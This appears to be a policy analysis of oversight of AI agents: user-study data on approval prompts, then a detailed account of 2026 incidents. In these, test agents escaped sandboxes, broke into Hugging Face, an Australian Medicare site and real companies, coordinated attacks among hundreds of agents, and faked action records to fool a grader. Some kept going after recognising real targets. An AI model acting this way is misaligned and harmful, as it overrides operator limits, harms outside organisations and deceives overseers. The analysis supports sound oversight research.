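Three of the researchers tried this on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source toolkit for agents. Many of the ratings come directly from settings in the code, such as the AutoGen setting that determines whether an agent waits for a person after every step.

Seven of the ten applications never consulted a person, but that alone does not show how risky they were. AutoTx never consulted its user, but it could use only preset tools inside a container. GPT-Academic always consulted its user, but it could run any code with access to the user's computer and the internet. As with the fare tracker and the payment assistant, the product that consults nobody can probably do less damage.

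The raters' agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Because developers can add tools that don't appear in AutoGen's own settings, agreement on actions was only 0.30, which is a serious weakness in a method meant to rate impact.

Code also shows little about the person responding to the program. "Always" means that the program waits for a reply, which could come from an expert or from someone who presses Enter without reading. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't assess users' competence. They also point out that one agent might consult its user while several sub-agents work without the user seeing them.

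One study found that most developers using one toolkit kept its default oversight settings. Claude Code asks for approval by default, which may explain some of the difference between its new and experienced users.

### Whether people who approve actions catch errors

An approval step provides nominal oversight by giving a person the power to say no, but that oversight is effective only if the person says no at the right time.

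In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests. In one scenario, a user lets the agent send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file and then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

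Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests, and saw one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
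| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

A definition based only on whether a person approves each action would treat all four groups alike, even though one group let through more than twice as many unsafe requests as another. The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. The volunteers were unpaid and had nothing of their own at stake, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory. Unsafe requests were also far more common than they would be at work, and people who see only one in a thousand might do considerably worse.

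*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied the review of finished work rather than permission requests. In the study, 36 programmers built small features with a coding agent. Some of the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks missed, and the programmers knew that the checks covered only basic functions. The programmers fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

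Advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A visible failure seemed to sharpen people's attention only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that mistakes are harder to catch after a run of good work.

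Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish how careful people think they were, what they visibly did, and whether they fixed the defect. They count only fixing the defect as effective oversight.

Commercial products often give the person approving an agent's actions little help. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in deployed agents show a raw command on a single line. The effect of a command can also be unclear from its text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

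Still, weak oversight can be much better than none. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 45% of the unsafe requests even with the least informative display, while automatic approval would have let every unsafe request through. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), which studied agents that operate on-screen buttons and menus, also found that supervision helped people avoid manipulative websites, though supervising took some of their attention.

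### Less control, or a different kind of control

The plainest interpretation of Anthropic's approval figures is that experienced users have less control, because every approval they skip is a lost chance to refuse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents misusing files and found that users' review, or the lack of it, contributed to 105, including 80 that involved automatic approval. However, nobody knows how many automatically approved sessions went well, so these reports can't show how much automatic approval raises the risk.

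*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Those who gave their agents more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often, so they don't seem to have made up for fewer checks with more careful ones. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review. Reviewing the code afterwards can't fully replace reviewing the actions, because a command that deletes data or exposes a password may leave no trace in the code.

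Anthropic's more favourable interpretation is that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent and intervene when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions fits this, as does the finding in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) that developers set limits in advance, plan jointly with the agent, monitor it as it works and review the results. Counting approvals misses most of this oversight. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

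Requiring fewer approvals could even reduce harm. Suppose a company's agent takes 1,000 actions a day, ten of them unsafe. If an employee reviews all 1,000 from short descriptions and performs like Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, between five and six unsafe actions go through, and the work takes about four and a half hours. Now suppose the company requires approval only for the 100 actions that spend money or delete data, and shows the employee their consequences. If those 100 include eight of the ten unsafe actions, the employee approves about two of the eight, and the other two go through without review. In total, about four unsafe actions go through, and the work takes under an hour.

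The result depends on choosing the right 100 actions. If only two of the unsafe actions are among them, between eight and nine go through. An outsider cannot tell from the number of approvals which of these situations the company is in.

Interruptions are also weaker evidence of control than they appear. Anthropic found that users made 32% of interruptions to supply missing context or corrections, but 17% because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because they already had enough help. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more correction. Good supervision can also fail to show up in the logs. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the people who fixed hidden defects spent more of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading.

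*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people who read through an agent's steps still missed small errors with large effects. Users also need a way to intervene. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop four of the 30 products, and two browser agents gave users no easy way to steer them once a task had begun. If an agent asks the user only after doing something irreversible, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls the exchange "notification rather than control".

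Anthropic advises policymakers not to require human approval of every action. Anthropic sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in this advice, but the experiments give it some support, because a reviewer who gets hundreds of uninformative prompts will probably miss a lot. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners, adds that people may keep approving actions because they are tired or under pressure to deliver, not because they trust the agent more. These findings don't weaken Shavit and colleagues' case for requiring approval of large, irreversible transactions, where an interruption can easily come too late.

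### Data that would decide between the two

A randomised trial could test both interpretations. Researchers would assign some users to approve every action and others to monitor an agent that runs by itself, then plant the same harmful actions in both groups' work. If experienced users have only changed their method of oversight, the monitoring group should stop about as many harmful actions as the approving group before the damage is permanent. If experienced users have lost control, the monitoring group should stop fewer, or stop them later.

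The trial would need to count more than refusals. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring detection, the quality of interventions, time, mental load and how well people recover from errors. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes a roughly similar experiment, which compares three ways of setting permissions by how much overreach each blocks, how many required actions the agent completes, and how many prompts and how much time each requires from the user.

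Companies could learn a lot from records they already hold. A later report from Anthropic draws on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people. The company could follow the same users before and after they turn on automatic approval, and record how many harmful actions occurred, how quickly someone stopped them and whether anyone could undo them. Comparing new users with experienced ones is less reliable, because people who had a bad experience with automatic approval may have quit before their 750th session. Outside researchers would need enough access to check the classifications.

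Any such study would also have to last for weeks. Hossain and colleagues' sessions took about 20 minutes, which is too short to show whether someone who watches an agent carefully on the first day still does so after the agent has gone a month without a mistake.

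## How the definitions apply to the agent incidents of 2026

Between April and July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems. Several organisations did not notice until a developer told them. The incidents are a hard test for the definitions because the agents' actions differed so much from what their designers had planned.

### What the agents were supposed to do

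The largest incident began when OpenAI tested agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran the agents in environments that it meant to be isolated, with some safeguards switched off to show what the models could do. Most of the agents used an unreleased research model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial one. Some agents began getting onto the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused accounts or software belonging to customers of two other companies.

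Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could complete in the intended way, and they were looking for a way to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading software worked. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged messages, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers by a forbidden method, but held back because they expected the grader to check how they got them. As METR understands it, OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the attack was unnecessary.

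OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three breaches. In each, a Claude model had to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into another machine on a fictional network. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test.

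- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web domain shared a name with the fictional target. It reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public registry. The package ran on 15 real systems, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

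In Australia, an OpenAI agent got into the system behind a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance programme. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent's task, in an internal test, was to find information online about public spending on medicine. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, the site refused some of the agent's requests on 18 June, and the agent got round the restriction. It viewed aggregate statistics and internal file names that were not public. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records. Three other public bodies may have been affected, but the Australian government had not confirmed this as of September.

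### Covered by the definition, perhaps excluded from the Act

All of these agents meet the EU's definition of an AI system. Each worked out its next step from its input with some independence from people, and its outputs could influence an environment. The definition includes virtual environments, so even a sealed test network counts. The agents also fit NIST's January description because each combined a generative model with software that let it choose among tools.

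NIST's further test for its January request, whether an agent can lastingly change anything outside itself, is harder to apply. A description of what the designers meant the agent to do would have given the wrong answer for both the Claude agents and the Medicare agent. The Claude agents were meant to affect only a simulation, but they could affect the whole internet from the start, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew. The Medicare agent resembles the research assistant with read-only tools that probably fell outside NIST's request, but TechRadar reports that the agent apparently wrote files to an internal government server.

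A system that meets the EU's definition may still fall outside the EU AI Act, because Article 2 contains two exclusions for research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a system or model on the market or into service, but it doesn't exclude testing in real-world conditions. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development.

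OpenAI's research model has the best claim to both. OpenAI says that it never intended the model for the public and that only a few staff used it, for internal research. But a court would have to decide whether research that helps a company build better products is solely "scientific". METR did not investigate whether the model would have contributed to commercial models, for instance by generating their training data.

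GPT-5.6 Sol is different because it is a commercial product. If it was already on sale in the EU in July, Article 2(8) would not obviously cover further tests of it. For Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, the answer also depends on whether each test took place before or after the model's release. METR estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol powered only about 5% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. The Act could therefore apply to a small minority of those agents and exclude the rest, although they worked together and did the same things.

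The limit on real-world testing might bring the excluded models back under the Act. The Act defines such testing, roughly, as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that it complies with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic had planned simulations. Either company could argue that an accident does not turn a simulation into a real-world test, while a victim could reply that the affected systems were real regardless of the plan. The definition's reference to purpose favours the companies. OpenAI would find that argument harder to make about the Medicare agent, which was looking for answers on live government websites. Even so, that test measured capability rather than compliance, and the Act may not apply at all to a test that affected a website in Australia.

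Excluding tests before release makes sense because developers need to find out what a model can do before they can decide how to restrict it, and regulating every experiment as a product would discourage testing. But the exclusion rests on the assumption that tests harm nobody outside the laboratory. These tests harmed outsiders, and they ran without some of the safeguards that customers' versions have. Other EU laws still apply to excluded research, so a company that lost personal data in such a breach could rely on data protection law.

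### The intended level and what happened

On Feng and colleagues' operator-to-observer scale, the ExploitGym agents were probably at level 5. They worked without asking anybody for help, some of them for days, and the staff could only read the logs and stop the agents. The Claude agents worked in much the same way. Feng and colleagues accept level 5 in a closed environment, and both companies thought their environments were closed.

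The agents stayed at level 5 throughout the breaches because people's formal role had not changed. The environment had changed, which would have invalidated a certificate of the kind Feng and colleagues propose, but only if somebody had noticed. The scale also describes a level 5 agent as one that finds its own way round obstacles, which could mean either trying a second website when the first is down or breaking into the first one.

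The Medicare agent's intended level is uncertain because the public accounts don't describe how closely anyone supervised it. If its designers meant it to work at level 4, it should have contacted a person when the website refused its request, but it carried on, as a level 5 agent would.

An observer's off-switch also works only if somebody decides to use it. On 27 June, monitoring software alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by ExploitGym agents on its own network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the Hugging Face breach until 20 July, a week after it ended.

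The agents had begun to supervise one another. One of them sent about a tenth of all the work assignments on the message board while it was active. Others announced plans and waited for objections, in one case for only about 40 seconds. Waiting for objections looks a little like the OECD's "medium" grade of action autonomy, but that grade depends on people having a veto, and no person was taking part.

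The OECD reserves the term "agentic AI" for coordinated groups of agents. OpenAI had launched separate agents and meant them to stay separate, but they organised themselves, and the system then also met the OECD's definition. A buyer or regulator who classified the system from its design documents would not have counted it as agentic AI.

The breaches may meet the ISO/IEC definition of autonomy, which almost no product on sale does. Under that definition, a system must be able to change its own goal or domain of use. OpenAI's agents were still trying to pass their tests, so their final goal had arguably not changed, but they moved from a test network to another company's servers. That move counts if working outside the intended domain is the same as changing it, which the standard leaves open.

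### Whether the conduct was uninstructed

The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are voluntary and appeared after the incidents, but the Hugging Face breach clearly fits their definition of a control incident. OpenAI instructed the agents to use only one specified flaw in the target software and used network controls meant to keep them off the internet. The agents ignored the instructions and got past the controls.

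METR notes that an agent may have taken an assignment from another agent as an instruction. Under the practices, an attack assigned this way still counts as uninstructed, because the other agents were presumably neither operators nor attackers. For preventing a repeat, though, a message from another agent is much like text that a thief plants on a web page, since either can divert an agent that would otherwise have kept to its task.

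The Claude breaches are harder to classify. Anthropic had told the models to break into another machine and had set no limits on where they could look. Nothing blocked their access to the internet, so they didn't have to bypass any barrier to reach it. But a prompt describing everything as a simulation implies that real companies are off limits, and the practices cover implicit policies.

The case is strongest for Opus 4.7. In all four of its runs, its written reasoning eventually identified the target as real, but the model continued. Mythos 5's reasoning correctly recognized that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that the model was in a simulation. The research model stopped once its reasoning identified the target as real, but it had already broken in.

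The October definition covers limits imposed by the agent's operator, but the barrier in the Medicare incident was the Australian government's. The agent's conduct would meet the definition only if OpenAI had told it, at least implicitly, to respect other people's restrictions. OpenAI probably had, since most people would assume that a request to look up spending figures includes that instruction. OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend".

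California's law sets a higher threshold. No one is known to have been injured, so the rule on loss of control would apply to none of the incidents. The rule on deceiving a developer might apply to the Hugging Face breach. METR found false records of an agent's actions in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed. However, these were small trials of the technique, and the agents were trying to fool an automated grader rather than OpenAI's staff. A regulator would also have to find that the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

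The threshold affects how soon a company must report. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach on 11 August and told the responsible Australian agency 30 days later, on 10 September, by emailing a public mailbox. California gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but the breach probably doesn't qualify as one. Australia has set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether anyone committed a crime and whether its laws are adequate. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts also show delays and worries within the government.

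Rules that treat an agent as a delegate make responsibility simpler to assign, because they attribute the agent's actions to whoever used it. If Hugging Face sued in California, for example, OpenAI could not argue that its agents had caused the harm autonomously. Identifying the particular agent would be harder, because many of OpenAI's test runs shared one set of credentials, and at Hugging Face the agents used other people's credentials. The agents had a similar problem when one accidentally posted under another's name. At least 19 of them then published cryptographic keys so that others could check who had written a message.

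### Open access or pursuit of a goal

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is how well a model's conduct matches what its developers want. On this explanation, the open internet connection was decisive. If Irregular's network had been sealed, the same models with the same prompts could have attacked only fictional companies. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, also attributes the breaches to misconfiguration.

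Anthropic has an interest in this explanation, since a network is easier to repair than a model. The explanation is still persuasive about how the breaches began, but less so about how they continued, because all three models had the same open connection and behaved differently once there were signs that their targets were real. Anthropic accepts that Mythos 5's efforts to publish the package fell short of the behavior the company wants, whatever the model had concluded about its surroundings.

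Access explains less of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had made mistakes, including the shared credentials, but the agents also exploited previously unknown flaws. OpenAI describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models might not have regarded their work as cheating. METR's later evidence suggests otherwise. The agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and they joined because they expected it to help the group.

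That evidence has limits. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and had far too many transcripts to read, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse them. METR warns that Sol sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. But OpenAI's review supports the same explanation. Before July, during training, the research model increasingly probed its surroundings for unintended ways to finish tasks and was sometimes rewarded for it.

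Instructions also affected how the models behaved. In preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI gave models the system prompt and scaffold that its customers use, and the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its previous level. Anthropic thinks that clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. If so, the tendency depends on the prompt and scaffold as well as the model, and testing the model alone would give a poor estimate of it.

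The definitions differ in which of these facts they take into account.

| Definition or test | Access left open | Goal pursued beyond authorised scope |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "AI system" | No | No |
| Feng and colleagues' levels | Only through a certificate's description of the environment | No |
| ISO/IEC, "autonomy" | No | Arguably, if the agent changes its domain of use |
| NIST, January 2026 request | Yes, if somebody checks the real connections | No |
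| EU Code of Practice, sources of risk | Yes, as part of a model's surroundings | Yes, as a tendency |
| California, "catastrophic risk" | No | Yes, if the model evades control and the potential harm is great enough |
| NIST, NSA and CISA, "control incident" | At most as a near-miss | Yes |

Only the Code of Practice covers both, as things for a provider to assess in advance. An auditor using NIST's January notice might have found Irregular's open connection before any model used it, but would have learned little about whether a model would stop when it found that the connection led to a real company.

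### Counts that are not rates

These incidents are not a reliable measure of how often agents misbehave. Anthropic found six affected runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. But the total includes every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and nobody has published how many of those gave a model both an open connection and a reason to use it. The rate among runs with both could be far higher. The incidents also don't show that newer Claude models behave better, because the three models involved faced different scenarios, and Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions.

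In the Hugging Face incident, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board when the attack began soon joined it. The agents did not decide independently, because they read one another's messages and used one another's discoveries. They were also not typical of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, because most of them had impossible tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

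The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two disclosures in nine days do not establish a pattern across the industry. They don't show that such breaches are rare either, because a developer that never searched its records would have nothing to disclose, and victims may not notice a breach themselves. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not detected the intrusions, and Australia learned from OpenAI that it had been breached.
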